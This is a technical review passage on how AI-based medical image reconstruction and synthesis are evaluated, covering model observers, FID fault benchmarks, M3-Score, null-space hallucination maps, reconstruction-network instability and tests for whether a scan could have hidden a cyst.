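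Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, found a similar conflict in simulated images of a faint blob on a lumpy background. Denoising raised SSIM from 0.37 to about 0.95, but all five main observers detected the blob less well than in the noisy images. Adding layers to the denoising network raised SSIM slightly more and made the strongest observers worse at detection. Denoising preserved larger blobs better, and Li and colleagues attribute this to larger blobs contributing more to the squared error used for training.

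The mismatch between similarity scores and detection also occurs without neural networks. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) describes earlier MRI results in which conventional methods greatly improved SSIM and pixel error but improved a model observer's AUC only slightly.

In theory, no processing can help an ideal observer, because it already uses all the relevant information in the noisy image. Denoising can only help observers who use that information imperfectly, as people do. For example, Li and colleagues found that a very simple network detected the blob better after denoising. A model observer is therefore informative about people only if it shares their limitations. Earlier studies found that Yu and colleagues' observer performed similarly to people on heart scans at about a tenth of the normal dose.

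Developers can also train a denoising network to preserve the features needed for a task. *DEMIST* (2023) describes a network designed to keep heart defects detectable. The network improved detection compared with the low-dose images at every dose tested, and it outperformed denoising without this aim in 15 of 18 combinations of dose and defect.

### What these tests settle and what they cost

A well-designed reader study tests whether radiologists can still make a given diagnosis, which is what matters to a hospital, but it is slow and expensive. Using data on 50 knees, Konovalova and colleagues calculated that confirming a 3% improvement in radiologists' performance would take up to 3,861 cases. Rare hallucinations would be even harder to count.

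Model observers avoid most of this burden, but someone has to show that they behave like people. In an FDA study, *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model observer to tell whether a short line or a pair of dots had been inserted into a simulated brain scan. They trained it only on sizes and brightnesses at which a person had told the two apart in all 50 trial pairs, so that it would not learn distinctions too fine for human eyes.

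At 4.9-fold acceleration, a U-Net gave higher PSNR and SSIM than a conventional reconstruction of the same data and made the shortest signals somewhat easier to identify. But the observer's AUC was still about 25% lower than with full scans for signals 4 mm long, and 5% lower for signals of 5 mm. The researchers retrained the observer for each type of reconstruction, so the images' unfamiliar appearance is less likely to explain the drop than in the prostate study.

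Each of these results applies only to the task tested. Radiologists rarely need to tell a line from two dots, and a network that preserves that difference could still erase a faint tumour. In the disk, heart and blob tests, the observer also knew exactly where to look, so a false lesion elsewhere in the image would have had little or no effect on the result. A test for invented structure needs an observer that searches the image, as the prostate detector did.

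### How rarely brain MRI studies include readers

Mai and colleagues, who calculated how little PSNR changes when a small stroke disappears, also reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity score, such as PSNR or SSIM, and a reader assessment on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic judgments.

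Few studies involved readers where hallucination was a known concern. Of 80 studies of generative methods, 31 mentioned hallucination or unstable results, but only 9 of the 80 involved readers. The share was similar for networks built around the physics of the scanner (4 of 37), and none of the 17 studies of self-supervised methods, which learn without complete reference images, involved readers.

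The studies named 11 public datasets, none of them assembled to cover acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. One set of expert labels for fastMRI scans includes 113 marks for lacunar infarcts, but it doesn't distinguish new strokes from old ones, and it covers none of the diffusion scans that doctors use to tell them apart. A network could get the top score on all these benchmarks without anyone having tested whether its images still show a new stroke.

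Mai and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the gap. Engineers can get raw scanner data, but mostly from people without acute disease. Hospitals have the patients and the radiologists but seldom have the raw data. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released their code and used readers.

The figure of 18 is a minimum. The reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and keywords, and did not measure how reliably they had assigned them. By those labels, only 84 studies reported a pixel-based score, which Mai and colleagues consider implausibly low. They also could not obtain 81 reports, and reader studies were more common among papers behind paywalls. Still, if all 57 reader studies they identified had reported a fidelity score, the share would rise only to 22%.

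They found no study that used a model observer, but none of their search terms named one. The FDA study on simulated brain scans, which appeared five months before their search, did use a model observer, so the true number is small but not zero.

### Five requirements

From these gaps, Mai and colleagues derive five requirements for anyone who wants to show that a reconstruction method is safe:

1. Report a measure of the relevant region or diagnostic task next to every whole-image score.
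2. Compare the score with readers' judgments on the same data before claiming that it reflects diagnostic quality.
3. Use an evaluation that still works when there is no clean, aligned reference image.
4. Test the method under changed scanning conditions and treat the outcome as a main result.
5. Test specifically for hallucinations in the image, because a check against the recorded data misses extrinsic ones.

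Mai and colleagues also require the test data to contain the disease in question. Their requirements are sensible, but they set no pass marks and have not shown that studies meeting the requirements catch more errors. The prostate study meets the first requirement and attempts the second on a small scale, with one radiologist and 30 patients.

Klontzas and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, want people to evaluate the diagnostic quality of AI-generated images and judge whether they are interchangeable with conventional ones. They also warn that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning, and that the reliability of a positive result depends on how common the disease is.

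In the prostate study, nearly half the patients had a suspicious lesion, and 74% of the detector's positive results were correct on full scans, compared with 61% on images restored from scans accelerated fourfold. If only one patient in ten had a lesion, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 27% of positive results would be correct on full scans and 17% on the accelerated ones.

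## CT scans and chest X-rays with known faults: what FID detects and misses

Suppose a hospital scans 500 patients, and a filing error gives each patient the scan of the next person on the list. FID doesn't compare images in pairs, so it would still be zero, while PSNR and SSIM, which do, would fall sharply. A cancer detector would still find the tumours, but they would be attributed to the wrong patients.

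FID measures how realistic a set of images is, but not whether each image accurately shows its patient. Synthesis is therefore a fairer test of FID than reconstruction or translation, because synthetic images only need to be realistic. Even for synthesis, FID is useful only if it rises when the images contain faults.

### Faults added on purpose

Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, damaged real lung CT scans and chest X-rays in known ways and calculated how FID and other scores responded. For each test they took 200 CT scans or 1,024 X-rays, made a damaged version of the set, and compared both versions with the same real images from other patients. For FID, the response was

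$$\Delta = \mathrm{FID}(\text{damaged},\text{reference}) - \mathrm{FID}(\text{undamaged},\text{reference})$$

They repeated most tests 20 times with different selections of patients. A fault counted as detected only if the median response was positive, its 95% confidence interval lay above zero, and it exceeded the normal variation between sets of undamaged scans. They tested most faults at four severities. The table lists some of the faults.

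| Fault | CT, weakest to strongest | Chest X-ray, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image brighter or darker | 25 to 200 Hounsfield units | 2.5% to 20% of the range |
| Blur | 0.5 to 4 mm | 0.5 to 4 mm |
| Slices replaced by a copy of the slice before | 5% to 40% of slices | Not applicable |
| Lung, heart or aorta enlarged or shrunk | 5% to 30% | Not tested |
| Chest bent out of shape | Not tested | 4 to 32 pixels |
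| One group of similar patients removed | 25% to 100% of the group | 25% to 100% of the group |
| Fewer different patients, with repeats | 90% down to 25% unique | 90% down to 25% unique |
| Copies of other patients' scans mixed in | 1% to 50% of the set | 1% to 50% of the set |

No score detected every fault. The published lists contain 233 settings, of which 186 have a fault and 47 are controls that leave the images unchanged. No general score reliably detected the copied scans, which is almost inevitable because a copy of a real scan is as realistic as the original. A separate program built to find copies did detect exact copies.

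Seyfarth and colleagues also tested whether FID could predict how much of a patient group was missing from a set of CT scans. They measured this with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. FID alone had an R² of −0.104, worse than always guessing the average. Adding a measure of how widely the images' features spread raised R² to 0.731. They chose this example after seeing the results, so other combinations may improve less.

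### Faults in anatomy

Whether FID and similar scores detected anatomical faults depended on which network extracted the image features. In CT scans, scores based on MedicalNet, which was trained on medical scans, missed more faults than scores based on CT-FM, which was trained only on CT. In X-rays, scores based on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were more sensitive to distorted anatomy than scores based on one trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans.

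Changing the extractor altered the result in 105 of 279 CT comparisons (37.6%) and 107 of 176 X-ray comparisons (60.8%). In CT, it mostly changed whether FID could detect a fault at all, while in X-rays it mostly changed how severe a fault had to be for FID to detect it.

Some of the misses probably come from how software prepares the images. MedicalNet's version of FID first shrinks each CT scan to 112 points along each side. At the voxel sizes in this study, those points are about 3 mm apart, so a 5 mm lung nodule spans fewer than two of them. The software also rescales each scan to a standard average and spread, which largely cancels a uniform change in brightness. For RadImageNet, the X-rays shrink from 1,024 pixels across to 224, which reduces the weakest deformation from 4 pixels to less than one.

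The benchmark was generous to FID in another way, because Seyfarth and colleagues applied each image fault to every image in the set. A real generator might get the heart wrong in one scan out of ten. Suppose a fault shifts an image's features by δ, and the sets otherwise match perfectly. If every image has the fault, the first part of FID rises from zero to |δ|². If only a share p of them has it, the average shifts by pδ, and this part rises to

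$$|p\,\delta|^2 = p^2|\delta|^2$$

A fault in one image out of ten therefore adds only a hundredth as much as the same fault in all of them.

None of the 186 faults added a nodule to a healthy lung or erased one from a diseased lung. Resizing a heart by 30% is a far larger change. The benchmark therefore helps show whether scores detect errors in gross anatomy, but it does not directly test whether they detect the small false structures that matter most to a radiologist.

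### The best autoencoder by pixel error and by FID

Seyfarth and colleagues then studied latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of an image and then expand it. A network called an autoencoder compresses and expands the images. Developers usually choose the autoencoder that best reproduces real images before training the generator.

To test this habit, the researchers trained a separate generator for each of 27 CT and 24 X-ray autoencoders. PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and two measures of pixel error ranked the autoencoders almost identically, with every rank correlation above 0.94. FID ranked the generators quite differently from how these measures ranked the autoencoders.

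| Measure | CT, lowest pixel error | CT, lowest FID | X-ray, lowest pixel error | X-ray, lowest FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by pixel error | 1st of 27 | 25th of 27 | 1st of 24 | 16th of 24 |
| Rank by FID | 22nd of 27 | 1st of 27 | 3rd of 24 | 1st of 24 |
| Generated images flagged as copies of training images | 47% | 78% | 7% | 13% |

Because of this mismatch, a developer who relies on PSNR or SSIM at the first stage may discard the autoencoder that would give the best FID score at the end. The mismatch does not show that FID is wrong, because autoencoders that compressed more lost more detail but probably left the generator with a simpler task.

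In both datasets, the generator with the lowest FID produced more apparent copies of training patients than the one whose autoencoder had the lowest pixel error, which is another reason to doubt that a lower FID meant a better generator. The percentages of apparent copies among the CT scans are probably too high, because each generated scan could match any of 800 training scans, while the researchers set the threshold using only 39 validation scans. But they used the same threshold for both generators, so the difference between them is still informative.

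The two CT generators also differed in how well they reproduced disease. Seyfarth and colleagues used a program that scores scans for 18 kinds of abnormality and compared its scores on real and generated scans. The generator with the lowest-error autoencoder was closer to the real scans for 12 of the 18, and the one with the lowest FID was closer for the other six. Each generator was trained only once, so some of these rankings might change in a second run.

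### Brain scans and simulated breasts

Tests on brain MRI gave similar results. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered real scans of tumours and blood vessels and calculated several scores that need no paired reference. Nearly all were insensitive to small anatomical changes such as a distorted tumour boundary. FID and related scores could also misleadingly improve when a set contained memorised training images or lacked variety.

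Deo and colleagues compared these scores with how well existing software could outline tumours and vessels in images from three types of generator. The scores and the outlining results ranked the generators differently. Synthetic images have no true outline to check against, so the researchers trained another network to estimate the quality of each outline. Because the study compares one automatic estimate with another, it is weaker evidence than the tests with known alterations.

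Scoring a three-dimensional scan as separate slices can also give false reassurance. *Volumetric Conditioning Module to Control Pretrained Diffusion Models for 3D Medical Images* (2024) shows wrongly synthesised brains with noisy white matter that had a better slice-based FID. In another failed example, FID calculated on whole volumes detected a fault that slice-based FID missed. A copied slice, like those in the CT benchmark, would be hard to detect slice by slice because each slice is real.

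Simulated images allow a stricter test, because researchers know exactly how the images should vary. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues, 2022) trained the GAN StyleGAN2 on simulated breast tissue and ultrasound. The generated images looked realistic, had good FID scores, and had the right overall brightness and typical feature size.

The faults appeared when Kelkar and colleagues measured the images one at a time. In 130,000 simulated breast slices, the ratio of fat to glandular tissue formed four groups, corresponding to the four breast types radiologists use. This ratio affects cancer risk and how easily a mammogram reveals cancer. The GAN left out or misrepresented many of the groups. Some ligaments in its images were also broken, which never happened in the simulation.

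FID can miss such an error because it compares only averages and covariances. Suppose a feature has the value −1 in half of the real images and +1 in the other half, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the same average and variance would have an FID of zero for this feature, yet about two thirds of its images would have values between −1 and +1, where no real image has a value. Similarly, when Kelkar and colleagues trained the GAN on an equal mix of two ultrasound tissue textures, it produced too many images with values in between. The GAN failed to reproduce one texture when that texture made up only 5% of the training images.

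### Photographs or medical scans as training for the score

An obvious remedy is to replace the feature extractor trained on photographs with one trained on medical scans. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images*, defended ordinary FID. They generated liver CT images with four versions of a GAN and asked five people with a background in medical physics which images were real. The lower a version's FID, the more often people mistook its images for real, with a correlation of −0.91. But four versions is a small sample, and the correlation was significant only at the 10% level.

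In a later, larger study, *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023), Woodland, Castelo and colleagues trained 16 GANs on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. They calculated the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, with seven feature extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet. Five medical specialists judged whether images were real and rated their realism. The rankings from the ImageNet extractors mostly agreed with each other and with the specialists' rankings, except on brain MRI, where the specialists' rankings were inconsistent too.

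The RadImageNet rankings were erratic. On liver CT, they placed one GAN among the worst, although the specialists considered its images the most realistic. On chest X-rays, one RadImageNet extractor favorably ranked a GAN that had produced several images with obviously distorted anatomy, according to a thoracic radiologist.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that medical training improves a score, but they are weaker evidence that ImageNet features are good. The best correlation with the specialists' ratings across all 16 GANs was 0.475, with p = 0.064. Woodland and colleagues call this significant, but it does not meet their own threshold of 0.05. Each specialist saw only ten generated images per GAN, so a difference of six percentage points in how often they took them for real amounts to three answers out of 50. The specialists also judged only realism, as in the real-or-synthetic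 tests of translated scans.

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, do without a neural network. They describe each image by 464 radiomic features, which are standard formulas for properties such as brightness, contrast and texture, some of them calculated after filtering the image for coarse or fine detail. They then compare the two sets with the Fréchet distance d_F:

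$$\mathrm{FRD}=\log d_F\bigl(f(D_1),f(D_2)\bigr)$$

D₁ and D₂ are the sets of images, and f calculates the features. A developer can see which features differ, which is difficult with FID. Konz and colleagues report that FRD outperformed FID at detecting scans from unfamiliar sources and at evaluating translated and synthetic images. They also found that FRD correlated with radiologists' views of image quality and was more stable with small datasets. However, they calculate the features over the whole image, so a small lesion would probably change most of them only slightly.

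Konz and colleagues also found that RadImageNet features improved on ordinary FID in some respects, which seems to conflict with Woodland and colleagues' findings. But the two groups used different tests, and an extractor could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Woodland and colleagues tested which score matched people's judgments of realism, while Konz and colleagues gave much weight to how well other software performed on the images.

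The 2026 benchmark partly supports each side. RadImageNet features detected brightness changes in X-rays earlier, while ImageNet features were more sensitive to blur, noise, missing patient groups and distorted anatomy. The CT tests are less relevant to this dispute because both of their extractors were trained on medical data. FRD did not settle the choice of autoencoder either, since it ranked the one with the lowest pixel error best for CT and the one with the lowest FID best for X-rays.

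### Three numbers instead of one

*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) also uses medical features, but takes them from a network trained on RadImageNet's scans without their labels. It replaces the single score with three. Fidelity measures the distance between the real and generated sets, memorization is the share of generated images unusually close to a real one, and coverage is the share of real images with a generated one nearby.

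The fidelity score depends on k, a measure of similarity between two images' features that is 1 if they are identical:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(r,r')}+\overline{k(g,g')}-2\,\overline{k(r,g)}$$

The bars mark averages over pairs of real images r and generated images g. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to images in the other set as to those in its own, so the distance is zero. Unlike FID, this formula does not reduce each set to an average and a covariance, so it can distinguish two separate groups from one broad group in the middle.

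Nishankar and colleagues tested the scores on brain MRI slices, using 500 real slices from 500 patients as the reference.

| Set compared with the reference | Fidelity distance | Memorization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slices from other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Output of a diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Same output, half replaced by near-copies of real slices | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |

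The diffusion model's images were close to the real ones but covered only 38% of them, a weakness that a single score could hide. In the last row, replacing half of the output with near-copies of patient images cut the fidelity distance by three quarters and brought coverage close to 100%. A developer who looked only at those two numbers would prefer the model that copied.

The memorization score is meant to detect copying, but it is hard to interpret alone. Real slices from other patients scored 0.478 although none was a copy, because the threshold is the median distance between a real slice and its nearest real neighbour. A perfect generator would therefore score about 0.5, and a set in which half the images were copies also did. The misfiled hospital scans would be easier to identify as copies, because their fidelity distance would be zero and their memorization and coverage would both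 be 100%. These scores would not show that the scans belong to the wrong patients.

Coverage corrects a fault in an older measure, recall, which draws its neighbourhoods around the generated images. When Nishankar and colleagues removed 80% of the diffusion model's images, the remaining ones lay further apart, so their neighbourhoods grew and recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. Coverage, which draws its neighbourhoods around the real images, fell from 0.384 to 0.152. However, the researchers removed images at random, so they did not test whether coverage detects the absence of a particular disease.

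M3-Score also varies less than FID with the number of images. For the same diffusion model, average FID was 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500, while the M3 fidelity distance stayed between 0.072 and 0.075. FID values calculated from different numbers of images are therefore not comparable.

To test whether M3's fidelity distance responds to disease, Nishankar and colleagues added noise to brain tumours or to healthy regions of the same size and shape. The distance rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as much for the tumours, compared with at most 1.1 times for scores using Inception-v3, the usual FID network. But M3's distance was zero unless the noise was strong, with a standard deviation of at least 45 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers erased the regions instead, each score changed by a similar amount for tumours and healthy tissue. They acknowledge that these tests do not establish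 sensitivity to hallucinated or missing lesions.

In a more worrying test, Nishankar and colleagues placed a black square 64 pixels wide over the centre of every real brain slice, which raised the fidelity distance from zero to only 0.044. The diffusion model's intact, realistic brains had a distance of 0.073, so they were rated further from normal than real brains with the centre blacked out. FID ranked the two sets the other way round, at 212.7 for the brains with the square and 68.4 for the synthetic ones. Nishankar and colleagues regard M3's weak response as robustness to artifacts, but it is a serious drawback in a score meant to detect erased tissue.

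## Hallucination maps in brain MRI: separating measured from supplied content

Unlike FID and M3-Score, an error map can show where a false structure is in one patient's scan. A researcher makes the map by subtracting the true image from the output, so the true image must be available. But the map mixes errors from different sources, such as noise in the scanner's signal and false anatomy that the software added. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) proposed hallucination maps to separate these errors. The method divides every image into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space, which leaves no trace in the measurements.

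### An object with three pixels

Suppose a scanner images an object of three pixels but makes only two measurements. One reading is the sum of the left and middle pixels, and the other is the right pixel alone:

$$y = Ax,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A healthy patient has the image (5, 5, 2), which gives readings of 10 and 2. A sick patient has a bright middle pixel and the image (3, 7, 2), which also gives 10 and 2. The scanner fixes the average of the left and middle pixels but not the difference between them. The sick patient's image therefore splits into a measured part and a null-space part:

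$$(3,7,2) = (5,5,2) + (-2,2,0)$$

The scanner would record nothing from the null-space part alone, because −2 and 2 cancel.

Now suppose that the software gives the healthy patient the image (3, 7, 3).

| | Left | Middle | Right | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Output | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 and 3 |
| Total error | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Error in the measured part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
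| Error in the null space | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Checking the output against the raw data reveals the error in the right-hand pixel, because the output implies a reading of 3 and the scanner recorded 2. The software can correct this error without a reference image, which changes the output to (3, 7, 2). The corrected image matches the data exactly but still shows a false bright middle pixel in a healthy patient. Repeating the check can't detect this error, because a patient whose middle pixel really was bright would produce the same readings. This kind of error is called an extrinsic hallucination, and Kim and colleagues have planted some in MRI scans to test the usual scores.

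Learned assumptions can supply structure in the null space, where no check against the measurements can find it, as in the middle pixel. A badly trained network can also alter the measured part, as in the right pixel, and there the check works. Mai and colleagues' statement that structure supplied by learned assumptions lies in the null space is therefore too broad.

In a real scan the null space is very large. Bhadra and colleagues simulated single-coil MRI scans of 320 by 320 pixels using a third of the k-space data. Such a scan omits about 68,000 of the 102,400 k-space values, and any pattern made only of the missing frequencies does not change the measured data.

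### Content that the data barely fix

Some content affects the data too weakly to be recovered reliably. Suppose the scanner in the example also records a hundredth of the difference between the left and middle pixels. This reading is 0 for the healthy patient and −0.04 for the sick one, so in principle the two can now be told apart. But if noise typically shifts a reading by 0.1, it hides that difference. Multiplying the reading by 100 to recover the original difference would also multiply the noise, giving an error of about 10.

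Bhadra and colleagues treat such content as unmeasured. They use the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the forward model as a list of image patterns u, each with a signature v in the data and a strength s with which the scanner records it. Keeping only the P strongest patterns gives the truncated pseudoinverse:

$$A=\sum_n s_n v_n u_n^{\dagger},\qquad A_P^{+}=\sum_{n=1}^{P}\frac{1}{s_n}\,u_n v_n^{\dagger}$$

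The truncated pseudoinverse reconstructs an image from the data by dividing each pattern's signal by that pattern's strength. It leaves out the weak patterns, for which this division would mostly amplify noise, and they then count as part of the null space. The cut-off P depends on how much noise the user will tolerate, so the border between measured and supplied content is partly a choice.

The two hallucination maps follow from this split. For an output x̂, a true image x and data y, they are

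$$M_{\text{meas}} = A_P^{+}A\hat x - A_P^{+}y$$

$$M_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{1}(\hat x_{\text{null}})\odot(\hat x_{\text{null}} - x_{\text{null}}),\qquad x_{\text{null}} = x - A_P^{+}Ax$$

The measurement-space map compares the measured part of the output with what the data alone support, so it needs no true image. The null-space map compares the supplied content with the truth. The symbol **1** stands for a mask that is 1 at pixels where the output's null-space part is nonzero, and 0 elsewhere. For the healthy patient in the table, the measurement-space map is (0, 0, 1) and the null-space map is (−2, 2, 0).

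The mask can keep an erased structure off the null-space map. If the software reconstructs the sick patient's image as (5, 5, 2), it erases the bright pixel, but the map is blank because the output has no null-space part. Bhadra and colleagues intended this, since they did not want an image made without any assumptions to count as a hallucination. Yet an output of (4.99, 5.01, 2), which looks the same, has a map of (1.99, −1.99, 0). A neural network's output will seldom have a null-space part of exactly zero, so the mask matters mainly when researchers compare networks with the plain pseudoinverse.

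### A network trained on adults and tested on children

Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 brain images of adults from the fastMRI collection. They tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images from a collection of scans of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. For comparison, they also reconstructed the images with total variation and with an untrained network, whose output is adjusted to fit one patient's data. They added noise to all the test data, including random shifts in the signal's phase to imitate errors in the forward model. For simplicity, they did not truncate the set of measured patterns.

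A raw hallucination map contains many small errors that would not mislead anyone, so the researchers processed each map to find coherent structures. They ignored everything outside the head, evened out the distribution of brightness and blurred the map. They then marked the pixels above the 95th percentile and discarded any marked region smaller than 100 pixels. They processed the ordinary error maps in the same way.

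In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure. The processed error map marked it but the null-space map did not, because the structure came from the phase noise. The error map alone could not have shown whether the structure came from noise or was added by the network. Across all the test images, the regions marked in the null-space maps clustered in similar places, while those marked in the error maps were more scattered and partly in other locations.

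For images of adults, the U-Net's null-space maps were mostly faint. The other two methods smoothed away fine structures, and this loss also appears as hallucination in the maps, although Jin and colleagues' definition excludes it. For images of children, the U-Net lost its advantage. One of its images contained distinct false structures that neither of the other methods produced, and these structures showed up in the null-space map.

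Bhadra and colleagues also calculated SSIM inside the marked regions. The table gives the median for each method.

| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In the U-Net's images of children, SSIM was clearly lower inside the marked regions than elsewhere, so it was sensitive to these errors when calculated within those regions. The methods' medians are only roughly comparable, because each method has its own marked regions. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so age and surgery may not be the only reasons for the U-Net's decline.

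The maps reveal less about the causes of errors than Bhadra and colleagues suggest. They write that errors in the null space come solely from the method's assumptions. But a network estimates the missing content from noisy data, so noise can change that content too. Such errors can also occur when the assumptions are accurate, as with the posterior sampler in the earlier lesion example.

### What the maps require

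The null-space map requires the true image, so a hospital that has only the fast scan cannot make one. It can make the measurement-space map, but that shows only the errors that software could correct anyway. (The patch-based method sFRC, which Kc and colleagues compare with these maps, also needs a reference.)

Both maps also require an accurately known linear forward model. Heckel and colleagues point out that movement during the scan and irregularities in the magnetic field can leave the model only partly known. An error in the model puts the border between measured and supplied content in the wrong place.

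Separating measured from supplied content is easy for a simulated single-coil MRI scan, because a Fourier transform splits the recorded frequencies from the missing ones. Other scanners require a full decomposition of the imaging matrix A. Even for one slice of 320 by 320 pixels with a third of the data, A contains about 3.5 billion numbers, and the matrices for three-dimensional scans are far larger. Bhadra and colleagues list approximations that take less computation, including iterative and randomised methods and networks that learn the split.

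The thresholding step is another weakness because it marks the highest 5% of values in every map, however small the errors are, so a nearly perfect image can have as much marked area as a poor one. The minimum region size of 100 pixels could also hide important faults. With pixels 0.7 mm wide, a round region of that size is about 8 mm across, larger than the 5.8 mm infarct in the PSNR example, although the blurring step enlarges small errors. Bhadra and colleagues chose these settings by hand as a simple illustration and do not present them as optimal.

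### Small changes that alter the whole image

Some networks go wrong even where the data contain enough information. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks in three ways. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter the output as much as possible:

$$\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|\ \text{large, while}\ \|r\|\ \text{is small}$$

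Here f is the network and r is the change to the image. The researchers also added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans to test whether small details survived, and they gave the networks more data than in training. Dashes in the table mark results the researchers did not illustrate.

| Network | Scan and data | Tiny worst-case change | Added symbols or text | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
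| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Real detail washed out | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe artifacts | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Severe artifacts | Partly degraded | No gain |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Severe artifacts | – | Worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | Lost | Worse |

Conventional methods withstood the same tiny changes, so the data still held the information and the networks failed to use it. These faults therefore differ from unavoidable errors in the null space. For Deep MRI, the largest change produced an image that a doctor would reject at once, while the smallest was invisible in the input but produced artifacts that looked like anatomy. PSNR did reveal one of the problems, since it fell for three networks as the amount of data rose.

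A deliberate search finds the worst-case disturbance, which a real scanner might rarely produce. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large statistical tests could show these artifacts to be infrequent. Ell 50's failure is also unsurprising, since its developers had trained it only on pictures of ellipses.

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces both hallucination and instability to the null space, also called the kernel, and explains why accuracy and stability conflict. In the example of the three-pixel scanner with an extra, faint reading, a network that gets both patients right has to turn a change of 0.04 in the data into a change of about 2.8 in the image, a seventyfold increase. Noise of 0.1 could then add or remove the bright pixel. A network that ignores the faint reading is stable, but it produces the same image for both patients and is wrong about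 at least one.

The *SIAM Review* version, *The Troublesome Kernel*, proves that a method that does too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another. It also shows that hallucinations and instabilities, if they occur, are not rare events, and that standard training may encourage them. The theorems do not give the rate at which a particular hospital's scans would contain false structures.

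### Testing whether a scan could have missed a cyst

In a May 2026 paper, Iagaru and colleagues turned the idea of transferred details into a test. They prove that a method whose outputs look realistic and fit the data invents a detail in one patient if and only if it is very accurate for another patient who has that detail and nearly the same data. In the three-pixel example without the faint reading, software that answers (3, 7, 2) is perfect for the sick patient and therefore gives the healthy patient a false bright pixel. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, does not protect against this.

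They demonstrated the effect on small pictures of handwritten digits, which they shrank and then enlarged with a network. Without noise, the network made almost no mistakes on 100 test pictures. As they added noise, different digits became harder to tell apart in the shrunken pictures, and the network produced false digits more often. At the highest noise level, it turned a 4 into a 9. The outputs still agreed with the noisy inputs, so a data check would have passed them.

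For medical scans, Iagaru and colleagues propose a test that a radiologist could apply without a true image:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the data.
2. Copy a detail, such as a cyst, from another patient's scan to the place in question.
3. Remove the part of the change that the scanner would have recorded, and blend the rest into the reconstruction.
4. Look at the result. If it shows a convincing cyst, the data cannot rule one out.

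Suppose the three-pixel scanner's reconstruction is (5, 5, 2) and a doctor wonders whether it has missed a spot of brightness 4. A spot in the middle pixel would change the image by (0, 4, 0), and the null-space part of that change is (−2, 2, 0). Adding this part to the reconstruction gives (3, 7, 2), a plausible image of a sick patient that fits the same data, so the spot could be there. A spot in the right pixel would change the image by (0, 0, 4), which has no null-space part, so a reconstruction that fits the data cannot have missed it.

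Iagaru and colleagues tried the test on fastMRI brain scans with eightfold acceleration. They added blood vessels to one scan, removed some from another, replaced a ventricle and added a cyst of the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain. The altered scans looked realistic and produced almost the same data as the originals. When a U-Net reconstructed the altered scans, none of the changes appeared in its output, so it would have erased the same cyst from a real patient's scan.

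The result was different for a larger mass because much of it affected the data. What remained after the third step no longer resembled the original mass, so a reconstruction that fitted the data could not have falsely added or left out the whole mass.

To measure the errors, Iagaru and colleagues automatically swapped ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 suitable pairs. The U-Net's worst-case errors were similar in size to the theoretical minimum, which is half the difference between the two images in a pair, but were rarely that low. Reaching the minimum requires an output halfway between the two images, whereas the U-Net's output usually matched neither. Some errors exceeded the theoretical maximum, which is the full difference, because two images cannot represent every image that fits the data.

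The test shows that a cyst is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is, and a person has to judge whether the altered image looks realistic. Iagaru and colleagues also simulated a single coil by combining images from several. A real scanner with several coils records more information, so a hospital scan might contain usable traces of some details that disappeared here.

### Several images that all fit the data

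*Mind the Detail*, by Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, describes a program that generates alternative images automatically, so a radiologist doesn't have to suspect a cyst before testing for one. It starts from one reconstruction of a knee scan and selects regions where disease is likely, or a doctor can mark a region with a box. It then changes the image in those regions so that a disease-detecting network responds to them as differently as possible. After every step, the program puts the recorded k-space values back, so each alternative fits the data. A limit on the total change keeps the number of false findings low.

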